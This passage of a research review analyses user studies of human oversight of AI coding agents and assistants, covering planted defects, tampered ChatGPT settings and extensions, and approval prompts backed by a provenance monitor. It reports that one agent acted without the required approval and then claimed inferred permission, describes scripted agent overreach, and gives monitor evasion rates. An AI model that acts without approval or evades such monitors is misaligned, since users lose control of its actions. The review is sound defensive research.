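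Participants could reread the requirements, edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. They were warned in the instructions that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality. They dealt readily with the visible failures, but they had to pass the checks before moving on. They resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%), and the rate varied widely by task.

| What the code should do | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
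|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Used the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Used the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
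| Merge duplicate tags | Kept "HIIT" and "hiit" as separate tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The overall 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. People would have seemed to miss almost every defect if all six had been like the first, and to catch most of them if all six had been like the last.

Confidence barely changed from task to task, and it was almost as high when people missed the defect as when they resolved it (4.12 versus 4.30 in the first round, 3.94 versus 4.22 in the second). Asking users in a product how sure they are would therefore reveal very little about whether they had caught the problem.

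Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher (out of 5) on the task where they had succeeded.

### Checks that could not reveal the problem

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking of their own beyond running the required automatic checks. The researchers traced how far each person got, which shows where the 43 failures happened.

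| Where the check broke down | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In more than half of the failures, people made checks that had little chance of exposing the defect. In the task with members' charges, for example, the code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them, when it should have subtracted them from the total. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed the defect, and testing a cancelled charge would not have either, because the code handled cancellations correctly. A participant could have found the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should add up to zero, or by reading the code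 closely.

To think of that test, a person has to ask how this code might go wrong. Several participants left that question to the agent. One copied the instructions back to it and asked it to handle edge cases, and another asked it to write the tests and then ran them. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover, but it is a poor safeguard against a compromised agent, because the injected instruction may still be in the agent's input when the user asks it to check its own work.

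The table also shows that noticing a defect does not always prevent faulty code from being submitted. In four cases, participants found the defect but still handed in faulty code, and in five others they had the evidence in front of them. If the experiment had recorded only whether people ran extra tests, nearly all the participants would have seemed to be careful overseers.

### Skill, feedback and one good result in between

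Programming skill helped participants resolve the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In HAT-Lab, technical professionals had shown no advantage, but many of its tasks had little to do with their expertise, whereas checking the work in the coding study required programming skill.

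Participants also resolved more silent defects in the second round (18 of 35, or 51%) than in the first (10 of 36, or 28%). They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round, but the checks more often led them to recognise the defect. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. One participant, who had expected to do well on all three, said that failing one made them suspect "a trap in the questions" and check more carefully.

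This is mildly encouraging for the HAT-Lab researchers' proposal to train people with simulated attacks. But everyone got the feedback, so ordinary practice could explain some or all of the improvement. The participants also had good reason to be suspicious, because two thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty, whereas users whose agents are nearly always right don't have that experience to learn from.

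Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct piece of code came in between. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and it looks like complacency returning after a single good result.

The evidence for it is thin, though, and Dissanayake and colleagues themselves call the finding suggestive. The 11 cases came from six people. Participants also resolved about as many silent defects before seeing a visible failure in the round (39%) as after (40%), so the failure had no detectable effect overall. The paper's counts are also off by one, since 40% of 35 cases is 14 successes, but the two groups' successes (12 and 1) add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

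### Why an error is an imperfect stand-in for an attack

It is hard to say whether an attack would have been easier or harder to catch than these planted errors.

Injected instructions could be easier to notice than ordinary errors, since code that contacts an unfamiliar server may stand out more than a slightly wrong comparison of two class times.

But the usual way of checking code is better suited to finding errors than malicious additions. An error makes the code fail a requirement, so a person can in principle find it by testing each requirement. A compromised agent may meet every requirement and also do something extra, such as sending a copy of the data elsewhere. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 software developers, 63% said they compared an agent's code with the requirements, which would not necessarily reveal such an addition. Fewer (56%) said they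 inspected the list of changed lines, where the addition would at least appear.

Unlike an ordinary error, an attacker can also choose where to hide a change. If he knows that users rerun the supplied example, he can leave that example working. The 39% figure therefore doesn't show how many attacks programmers would catch, but the breakdown of the failures is still useful. Oversight can fail because a busy, confident person runs the wrong test, and there is no obvious reason an attacker's presence would make people better at choosing the right one.

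Earlier work on coding assistants suggests a similar gap between confidence and security. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which people using an AI assistant wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more effort into steering it produced fewer vulnerabilities. However, participants were not assigned to be sceptical, and those who were may have differed in other ways, such as knowing more about security. The result therefore does not show that telling people to distrust an assistant would protect them.

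### An assistant that someone had tampered with

One user study put an attacker between programmers and their coding assistant. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would accept vulnerable code, meaning code with a security weakness that someone could exploit. Participants used ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, to write two Python programs. One saved and displayed comments from a website, and the other encrypted and decrypted text. The study ran from November 2024 to May 2025.

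For eight participants, the researchers changed the ChatGPT account's saved settings so that ChatGPT would write vulnerable code. For the other 13, a malicious browser extension could replace the code when a participant copied it from the chat. The first method fits the definition of prompt injection, although the planted text was in the user's settings and not in material the assistant read for its task. The second changed the answer after the assistant had written it. ChatGPT was a chat assistant in both cases, so participants weren't supervising an agent that could act by itself.

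The 21 participants were unpaid volunteers. Fourteen were studying for a master's degree or doctorate and seven for a bachelor's degree. According to the paper, most had formal training in security. They had no time limit and usually spent about half an hour on the programs.

Seventeen of the 21 (81%) submitted code with the planted weakness in both programs. These were seven of the eight people with altered settings and ten of the 13 with the extension. The other four submitted neither weakness. When the researchers later asked everyone whether they had noticed anything unusual or noteworthy, two people said they had. One reported that the browser did not show the ChatGPT page as secure, but had submitted the vulnerable code anyway. The other noticed that the wrong text had appeared when pasting, and assumed a previous participant had copied it.

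None of the 21 participants in Ryu and colleagues' study recognised an attack. The researchers write that 7 of 8 and 10 of 13 participants did not notice the vulnerabilities, but this does not mean that the other four did. In their appendix, they attribute two of those cases to shortcomings in the attack itself. A third person typed the code out by hand and so never used the copy button that the extension relied on. The fourth was the one who blamed a previous participant.

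Going by the appendix, the attack reached 18 people. None of them recognized it, so the 95% confidence interval for the recognition rate, calculated as for the README readers, is zero to about 19%.

Results differed somewhat in a pilot group of 22 people who tried an earlier version of the extension. The researchers excluded this group from the analysis because they used its experience to improve the attack. Four of the 22 noticed an anomaly. One spotted a database weakness in the code and asked ChatGPT to avoid it. Two worked out that the copy button gave them different code from what was on the screen, and one of those two confirmed it by comparing both versions line by line. That person's first clue was the same browser warning that a participant in the main study saw and ignored.

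Analysing the improved attack separately was reasonable, since a real attacker would improve it too. But the pilot shows that some people can identify this kind of tampering when it leaves clues. Across both groups, 6 of 43 people (14%) noticed something, and two (5%) correctly explained the attack. These figures are only a rough indication, because they mix two versions of the extension with the altered settings, and because the attack did not work in many pilot sessions.

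Everyone in the main study used a tampered assistant, so the experiment has no false alarm rate and did not directly measure how often untampered ChatGPT would have produced the same weaknesses. In the pilot, 17 of 22 participants submitted neither weakness, and the researchers attributed 11 of those cases to the attack's shortcomings. This hints that ChatGPT does not regularly write code with these weaknesses by itself.

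The extension also shows that telling people to read the code protects them only if they read the version they are going to use. A participant could read a sound answer in the chat window, decide that it was safe, and then paste in different code. Ryu and colleagues add that even a careful reader would need to know about many kinds of vulnerability, including what counts as strong enough encryption, and that some malicious changes are almost invisible because different characters can look alike.

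### Whether thinking about attacks helped

After the tasks, 13 of the 21 participants said they had "rarely" or "never" considered that ChatGPT's output might be malicious. But 17 answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes" when asked whether they had considered that it might contain errors. People may therefore expect an assistant to make mistakes without considering that someone might be manipulating it.

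The researchers also report that people who had considered malicious output submitted fewer vulnerabilities (r = −0.44, p = 0.04), but the data can't show that awareness protected them. The correlation depends on the four people who submitted neither weakness. None of them had recognised an attack, and they avoided the weaknesses because of the attack's own shortcomings, which awareness could not have caused. The researchers also compared nine factors with the outcome, so one result at this level could easily be due to chance.

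Neither confidence in the task nor programming expertise was significantly related to the number of vulnerabilities. The study had only 21 participants, and almost all of them got the same score, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

### Leaked credentials in real projects

In real projects, reviewers often check a pull request, which is a set of changes proposed by a developer or an agent, before anyone merges it into the product. This gives people more than one chance to catch a weakness. However, in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 51% of developers said it was hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce.

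Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, searched 4,022 pull requests by coding agents for leaked credentials, such as passwords and access keys written into a file, where any reader can use them. According to the abstract, automated and human review together failed to detect 81.1% of the genuine credentials before the changes were merged.

That percentage is 60 out of 74 credentials. To find them, the researchers had two language models examine high-risk files, such as configuration files and scripts. The models flagged 294 possible secrets, of which 74 were genuine, live credentials. In a comparison with human judgements of 376 changes, the models had found about 78% of security problems of all types, so the count probably misses some leaked credentials.

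The researchers attribute 50 of these 74 credentials (67.6%) to human collaborators and the rest to agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found apparent credentials in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. But the rate varied widely between products, and Claude Code's was 3.3%, higher than people's.

Human reviewers did worse than the 81.1% suggests. A poster by Sakib and colleagues lists only automated tools as having reported the other 14 credentials, so none of the 74 has a recorded report from a human reviewer.

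People may still have noticed some of the remaining 60 credentials. The poster labels them "Silently Removed", which suggests that someone or something removed them without comment. A developer who spots her own password in a file may well delete it and say nothing. If some of the removals happened this way, 81.1% is the share of credentials that nobody reported, and the share that nobody noticed is lower. The label also doesn't fit well with the claim that these credentials got through review undetected, and neither the poster nor the abstract says when they were removed.

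Sakib and colleagues suggest that developers may have become less vigilant when working with agents. Testing that would require comparing these projects with similar ones that did not use agents, because people were leaking credentials long before coding agents existed.

These leaks were accidents, so they too are indirect evidence about injected instructions. In one respect, they should have been easier to catch than an attack, because an access key is usually a long, odd-looking string in plain view, and a reviewer can see that it doesn't belong there without working out anyone's intentions. Yet the only recorded reports of the leaks came from software built to look for them.

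## Approving single actions: what the prompt shows and what reviewers let through

A reviewer has to find a leaked access key among many other changes. An approval prompt covers one action, which should make a bad action easier to catch, but only if the prompt shows why it is bad.

Hossain and colleagues, who devised the invoice task, had 80 people make a total of 960 decisions about whether to let an agent act, using one of four versions of the approval prompt. People approved 55.0% of the malicious requests with the plainest version and 24.2% with the fullest.

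### One command or call at a time

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most of the 15 systems it covers ask users to approve single commands or calls. Manus, for example, asks about every terminal command. Devin, a coding agent, instead asks the user to approve a whole plan and later the finished changes. Users can also set rules in advance, an option that *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares with approving each action.

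Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four of them (the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, Claude Cowork and Codex) relied on frequent approval prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT asked about every action that a permission setting covered, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance.

They also found that some actions went ahead without a prompt. Claude, when set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking and later claimed to have inferred permission from the user's request. In ChatGPT's agent mode, the researchers could not allow or deny anything the agent did in its remote browser, including opening Gmail. This appears to conflict with *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which reports that ChatGPT Agent asks before sensitive operations. The two sources may have examined different versions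 of the product or counted different operations as sensitive.

People also approve unnecessary actions when the request shows everything they need to know. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 adults in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. Participants answered 20 questions about which personal data the assistant could share for a task. Five of the questions included data that the task did not need. Every question came with a warning that the agent or its tools might collect too much. The study involved no injected instructions, and participants could see the excess data.

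The paper reports that participants shared unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when it was presented as necessary, and concludes that many people believe the agent even when it is wrong. But the table behind this figure appears to group the answers by what participants themselves had judged necessary. If so, the 78.2% comes from people who had already made the mistake on their own, and it shows little about trust in the agent. The next row is more worrying, because participants who had correctly judged an item unnecessary still shared it about 38% of the time.

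Participants' decisions also depended on how sensitive an item looked. In about 46% of cases they withheld a social security number that the task needed, and in about 89% they shared a workspace name that it did not need. An attacker could exploit this by making a harmful request look routine, for example with a request involving a file called report.csv.

### Violations that only the history reveals

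In the invoice task, a plain request to send report.csv looks the same whether the file contains the permitted totals or the forbidden raw rows, so even users who read the request carefully have no basis for deciding whether to approve it.

The user can detect this cumulative violation only by comparing the file's history with the original restriction, unlike a local violation such as sending the file to a stranger.

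Software needs the same information. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files and data went into each new file and compares the pending action with the user's restrictions. They tested the monitor on 80 scripted cases of cumulative violations, then removed its components one at a time.

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations caught | False alerts on harmless cases |
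|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 of 80 | 5 of 120 |
| No links between files and their sources | 48 of 80 | 6 of 120 |
| No record of what had built up over earlier steps | 16 of 80 | 3 of 120 |
| No comparison with the user's restrictions | 30 of 80 | 15 of 120 |

The monitor missed four out of five violations when it had no record of what had built up, which put it in much the same position as a person with a plain prompt. The last row shows that a general warning about sensitive actions is a poor substitute for the user's own instructions, since without them the monitor missed most violations and raised three times as many false alerts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails support a similar conclusion, because whether a reply was legitimate depended on what the user had asked for.

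### Four prompts and 960 decisions

For the human experiment, Hossain and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through social media communities. Twenty people used each version of the prompt, and each person made 12 decisions. Half of the proposed actions were malicious.

The plainest prompt gave reviewers none of the history behind the pending action. The second version was an intermediate design, and the third added that history as a chronological log. The fullest version, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same evidence as the log but organised it around the result of the pending action. It showed what the user had asked for, the exact action under review and what that action would complete, and it let the reviewer check each claim against the evidence. In the invoice task, a ledger could show that sending report.csv would give the auditor raw rows although the user had allowed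 only totals.

The percentages fit 120 malicious and 120 benign requests for each prompt.

| Prompt | Malicious requests approved | Benign requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.0% (66) | 91.7% (110) |
| Intermediate | 43.3% (52) | 90.0% (108) |
| Chronological log | 32.5% (39) | 87.5% (105) |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% (29) | 85.8% (103) |

The gap between the plain prompt and the ledger is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each person's decisions on malicious requests count as a single observation, the p-value is about 0.04. Ledger users made 37 fewer unsafe approvals, but they also denied 17 of 120 benign requests, compared with 10 for the plain prompt. This trade-off would be less favourable in a product where nearly all requests are benign.

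Reviewers using the plain prompt could still tell some malicious requests from benign ones. They approved far more of the benign requests than of the malicious ones, so some of the scenarios must have contained clues that a reviewer could spot without the log.

About three quarters of the total improvement (22.5 of 30.8 percentage points) came with the log. People can therefore make some use of an agent's history if they can see it when they decide. Dziemian and colleagues' doubts about such logs may still apply to longer ones. The agents in Hossain and colleagues' separate software tests could take at most 15 actions, far fewer than an agent may take in an afternoon of real work.

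Several features of the experiment could have made people more careful than they would be at work. Their only task was to review requests, and about half of the requests were malicious. They also had no deadline, and denying a request did not delay any work of their own. On the other hand, they were volunteers judging other people's tasks, and someone whose own invoices were at stake might check more carefully. Hossain and colleagues describe their analyses as exploratory and did not preregister them (commit to them publicly before seeing the data).

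### The same evidence as a log and as a consequence

The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so comparing them tests whether organising the evidence helps. Log users approved 39 malicious requests, and ledger users approved 29.

After statistical adjustment, the ledger's unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower than the log's. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true difference if the statistical model is right, runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger may prevent a large share of the unsafe approvals that remain with a log, make no difference, or do slight harm. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, there is roughly a 90% chance that the ledger is at least somewhat better. That is a reasonable basis for a larger study, but it doesn't establish that the ledger works.

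Participants also understood the situation better and decided faster with the ledger than with the log. Speed alone doesn't show whether this was because they didn't have to work out the consequence themselves or because they accepted the ledger's summary without looking at the evidence beneath it. Either way of using the ledger leads to good decisions when the summary is correct.

The ledger did not help with violations that depended on several intermediate steps, even though these give a reader of the log the most to piece together and should benefit most from a summary. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed, and that a diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better. With only 20 people per prompt, though, results from a subgroup of the scenarios provide little evidence either way.

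### Better judgement or more denials

Users of the fuller prompts also denied more benign requests, so some of their apparent success could come from denying more of everything.

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well reviewers can tell harmful requests from harmless ones and how readily they deny requests. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a person judging the strength of the evidence in each case and responding once it passes a threshold, called the criterion. For an approval prompt, the evidence is how suspicious the request looks, and the response is to deny it. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how much harmful and harmless requests differ in how suspicious they look to the reviewer. The criterion can move without any change in sensitivity, as when a reviewer who has just read about an attack starts denying anything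 slightly odd.

The formula for sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(share of unsafe actions denied) − *z*(share of benign actions denied).

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and about 16% becomes −1. A *d′* of zero means the person cannot tell the two kinds of request apart.

Users of the plain prompt denied 45.0% of unsafe actions and 8.3% of benign ones, so

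*d′* = *z*(0.450) − *z*(0.083) = −0.126 + 1.383 ≈ 1.26.

Users of the ledger denied 75.8% and 14.2%, so

*d′* = *z*(0.758) − *z*(0.142) = 0.701 + 1.073 ≈ 1.77.

Under the same theory, these values imply that reviewers shown one harmful and one harmless request side by side would pick out the harmful one about 81% of the time with the plain prompt and 90% with the ledger.

The criterion, *c*, is the average of the same two *z* values with the sign reversed. Zero is neutral, and a positive value means the reviewer leans towards approval.

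| Prompt | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Intermediate | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consent ledger | 1.77 | 0.19 |

With each increase in the information the prompt showed, reviewers were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and more willing to deny requests.

If users of the ledger had still denied 14.2% of benign requests but had been no better than users of the plain prompt at telling malicious requests from benign ones (*d′* = 1.26), they would have approved about 43% of the malicious requests. Greater readiness to deny therefore explains about 12 points of the fall in malicious approvals from 55.0% to 24.2%, and better discrimination explains the other 18 or so.

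This distinction affects what a designer should do. A banner telling users to be careful might change their criterion and so reduce unsafe approvals, but only more evidence would help them tell apart two identical requests to send report.csv. Stanislaw and Todorov give a similar example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in criterion, and a remedy for that would fail if the inspectors had instead become less able to see the faults.

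Reporting these estimates to two decimal places overstates their precision. The 95% interval for the gain in *d′* from the plain prompt to the ledger runs from just below zero to about 1.06, under a standard approximation that treats every decision as independent. People clearly approved fewer malicious requests with the ledger, but it is less clear how much better they became at telling malicious requests from benign ones. The gain of 0.17 from the log to the ledger could easily be due to chance.

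Pooling the decisions of 20 people adds another error. Suppose two reviewers each have a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2. One is trusting and denies 50% of unsafe actions and about 2% of benign ones. The other is suspicious and denies about 98% of unsafe actions and 50% of benign ones. Together they deny about 74% of unsafe actions and 26% of benign ones, which gives a pooled *d′* of 1.28 instead of 2.

Stanislaw and Todorov therefore advise pooling only people with similar sensitivity and similar criteria. Morey et al. (2008) show that, in memory experiments, collecting more data does not remove the distortion caused by averaging over people or test items. They recommend a hierarchical model, which estimates the variation between individuals along with the overall result.

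Calculating *d′* for each person separately would not solve the problem. With about six benign requests each and the ledger's average false-alarm rate of 14.2%, about four in ten people would have denied none, and *z* of zero is minus infinity. The pooled figures are useful for seeing the direction of the changes, but a reviewer in another setting could have a very different sensitivity.

The formula also assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for harmful and harmless requests. That may be wrong if some malicious requests were obvious and others looked ordinary. A single allow-or-deny answer per request can't test this assumption, but ratings of how suspicious each request seemed could.

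### When the monitor behind the prompt is wrong

The ledger depends on a monitor that correctly identifies where the data came from. The human experiment assumed that the monitor was correct, so it measured what people do with good evidence. In a product, the evidence would sometimes be wrong or missing.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately on 120 violations and 120 harmless cases. It raised an alert for 107 violations (89.2%), missed seven, and returned "unknown" for six. Among the harmless cases, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. It too was weaker on violations that depend on history, catching 69 of 80 cumulative violations (86.2%) compared with 38 of 40 local ones (95.0%).

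The monitor performed worse under harder conditions. It caught 60 of the 80 cumulative violations (75.0%) when the researchers used a fixed strategy to evade it, and 51 (63.8%) when part of the record was missing. An attacker who kept adjusting to the monitor might evade it more often than the fixed strategy did. The researchers also made the 120 violations from 24 attack templates with five scripted variants each, so they were less varied than 120 separately designed attacks would be.

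An "unknown" at least shows the reviewer that something is missing. A violation the monitor misses is more dangerous, because the ledger could present a confident, reassuring but false account of the action. Hossain and colleagues warn that this could produce the automation bias the ledger is meant to counter, and propose an experiment with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries.

By a rough calculation, violations the monitor misses could cancel the ledger's advantage over the chronological log. Suppose the monitor catches 86.2% of cumulative violations, and reviewers approve 24.2% of those it catches. Suppose also that every missed violation looks harmless in the ledger, and that reviewers approve these as often as they approved benign requests, 85.8% of the time. They would then approve about 33% of all violations, the same rate as with the chronological log. This is a pessimistic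 case, because some missed violations would appear as "unknown". The monitor's errors would not necessarily affect reviewers using the log in the same way, because they could still find the evidence there if the monitor had the right records but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

The same monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. The researchers tested this with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in 120 malicious runs each. Blocking every alert and every "unknown" reduced the number of runs in which the agent took an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 for Llama and from 58 to 7 for Qwen. Each model also completed four fewer of the 120 harmless tasks. But when part of the record was missing, blocking every "unknown" reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%.

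The human and software results come from different sets of cases, so comparing them directly is unreliable. But reviewers using the ledger approved 29 malicious requests even though the screen showed correct evidence against them. Some reviewers may have misread the evidence, and others may have understood the consequence and thought it acceptable. Automatically blocking requests that the monitor correctly flags prevents both kinds of approval.

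## Setting rules in advance or deciding each time: a study of 113 non-programmers

Users can also make some decisions before the agent starts work. For example, a rule that the agent may never delete anything blocks deletions whether or not the user would have noticed a problem.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* covers 21 deployed systems, 14 of which let users write rules for the agent. Some of these rules are plain-language notes that the agent reads with the rest of its input, such as the CLAUDE.md file in Anthropic's Claude Code. Only the agent itself enforces these notes, so an injected instruction that misleads the agent can also make it break the rules.

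*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an experiment by Ting Yan, tested rules that software enforced. People who wrote their own rules stopped less overreach than people who decided on each action as it came up. Most of their rules told the assistant to ask them first, and they usually said yes when it asked.

### One simulated day with an assistant

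Yan recruited adults in the United States in August 2026 through UserTesting, a website for paid study participants, and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. After exclusions, 113 people remained. They followed an assistant through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and travel plans, and were told to make decisions as if "supervising a new assistant".

The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Each participant worked under one of three arrangements:

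- With per-action approval, they allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With automated review, a language model (Claude Sonnet 5) had judged each action before the study. It let eight run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- With standing rules, participants first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

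The automated reviewer therefore passed on all seven cases of overreach rather than deciding them itself. If it had blocked every action it passed on, it would have stopped all seven, but also three actions the user needed.

### Overreach without an attacker

Yan borrowed the distinction between the assigned task and extra actions from AgentDojo. The extra actions in AgentDojo come from injected instructions, but Yan had the assistant overstep without being attacked.

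In both cases, the reviewer sees a plausible action and has to work out whether it is part of what they asked for. Someone who approves a public post about their travels because it sounds like part of the trip would probably also approve it if the agent were following an instruction injected through an email.

The percentages don't estimate how many attacks people would stop, because attacks could be harder or easier to catch than the overreach in this study. The study's prompts described every action accurately, including the data, recipient or amount involved. An attacker can give a false reason for the action, as in the emails that claimed the assistant was pre-authorised to reply, or choose an action that sounds routine even when described accurately, such as sending report.csv to the auditor. However, most of the overreach in the study was mild, and someone who agrees to $12 of travel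 insurance might well refuse to send bank statements to a stranger.

### How much each arrangement blocked

| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time on decisions and rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.009, compared with p = 0.068 for automated review).

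The people who decided on each action as it came up let through about two in five cases of overreach. They blocked the rest while turning down only 5.9% of the actions the task required, so they could often tell overreach from necessary work.

Standing rules reduced the number of prompts but saved little time. Participants spent about 129 seconds in total, including about 98 seconds answering prompts, which leaves about 31 seconds for setting the rules. After adjustment, the total was 12.9 seconds shorter than with per-action approval, but the interval runs from 46.3 seconds shorter to 20.6 seconds longer. A second day under the same rules would save more time because participants would not have to set them again.

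Assignment to groups was not fully random. The standing-rules group was small at first, so Yan extended recruitment and put all the newcomers in it. The later recruits did not create the result, since the gaps were larger (25.0 and 19.0 points) among the 94 people who were recruited first and assigned at random. But only 16 of those 94 were in the standing-rules group, compared with 34 and 44 in the other two. If each group had been equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about once in 600 times. One possible reason is that more people gave up on the standing-rules version because of its extra step, in which case those who stayed may have differed from the people in the other groups.

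### Most rules said "ask me first"

The 35 participants with standing rules wrote 140 rules in total. They chose "ask me first" for 114, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. Sixteen participants chose "ask me first" for all four categories.

Together they faced 245 cases of overreach (35 people times seven actions):

| Rule that applied | Cases | Carried out | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
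| Ask me first | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Do it automatically | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the 148 cases that went ahead, participants had approved 133 at a prompt. If they had approved each kind of overreach at the per-action group's rate when prompted, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach overall, slightly more than the per-action group's 59.6%. The whole shortfall therefore comes from their extra approvals at prompts, and the rules themselves did no net damage.

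The next table shows how often participants approved each kind of overreach when a prompt asked them about it.

| Overreach | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
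| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The standing-rules column excludes people whose rule had already decided whether to allow the action. This inflates its figures somewhat, because the people most opposed to an action were the most likely to have forbidden it. Counting every "never" as a denial and every "do it automatically" as an approval lowers the overall figure from 66.8% to 60.4%, which is still far above the figures for the other two groups.

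### Why people with rules approved more

Participants may have liked some of the extra actions. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport, and a traveller can reasonably want insurance they did not ask for. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not require it, so approving such an action isn't necessarily a mistake.

Liking the actions can explain why approval was common in every group. But everyone saw the same script, so it could explain why approval was so much higher in one group only if the groups differed in taste. Before the task, every participant said how the assistant should handle two examples from each category. When Yan took these answers into account, the gap in approvals between standing rules and automated review hardly changed, going from 20.6 to 19.5 points.

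People's decisions can also change once the prompt appears. Participants with standing rules approved 24 of the 56 prompts about overreach of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never carry out. The wording may have contributed. The earlier question about bank accounts mentioned that "you didn't ask it to open" them, whereas the prompt described the action as reading recent bank transactions. The consent ledger shows the user's request, so it would have reminded participants that they hadn't asked for this.

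Fewer prompts may also have made the assistant seem safer. A person who sees it handle many steps alone and ask about only some might assume that the dangerous ones have already been filtered out. The result from the automated review group is evidence against a simple version of this idea. That group saw slightly fewer prompts and knew that the assistant was screening actions, yet it approved 46.1% of the overreach it saw, not significantly more than the per-action group. But participants in the automated review group had been told that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, so each prompt was also a mild warning, which could have offset any false sense of safety.

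Another possibility is that writing the rules increased people's trust. Someone who has chosen "ask me first" and then gets a prompt sees the assistant following their rule, and may be more inclined to say yes. They have also just passed up the chance to forbid that kind of action. The experiment can't test either idea. It did not measure trust, and participants' ratings of control, effort, uncertainty and understanding did not differ reliably between groups. Everyone who wrote rules also got prompts that depended on those rules, so the experiment can't separate the effect of writing rules from the effect of the prompts.

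A follow-up could separate these possible causes by having people write rules and then asking them about all 18 actions anyway. If they still approved more actions than people who had written no rules, writing the rules would be the likely cause. Giving some participants rules written by someone else would show whether it matters who wrote them.

### What a "never" rule can and cannot stop

A "never" rule works even if nobody notices a problem, which makes it the most promising part of the design against an attacker. The 16 "never" rules blocked all 31 cases of overreach they covered, but they also blocked 11 actions that users needed.

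Only some categories of "never" rules blocked necessary work. Ten of the rules were about private information, and they blocked 20 cases of overreach and no necessary work, because none of the day's tasks required private data. The other six blocked 11 cases of overreach and 11 necessary actions. If all 35 participants had forbidden access to private information, the share of overreach blocked would have risen from 39.6% to 54.3% without blocking any more necessary work. They could not have known when they set the rules that no task would require private data, so choosing to be asked was reasonable.

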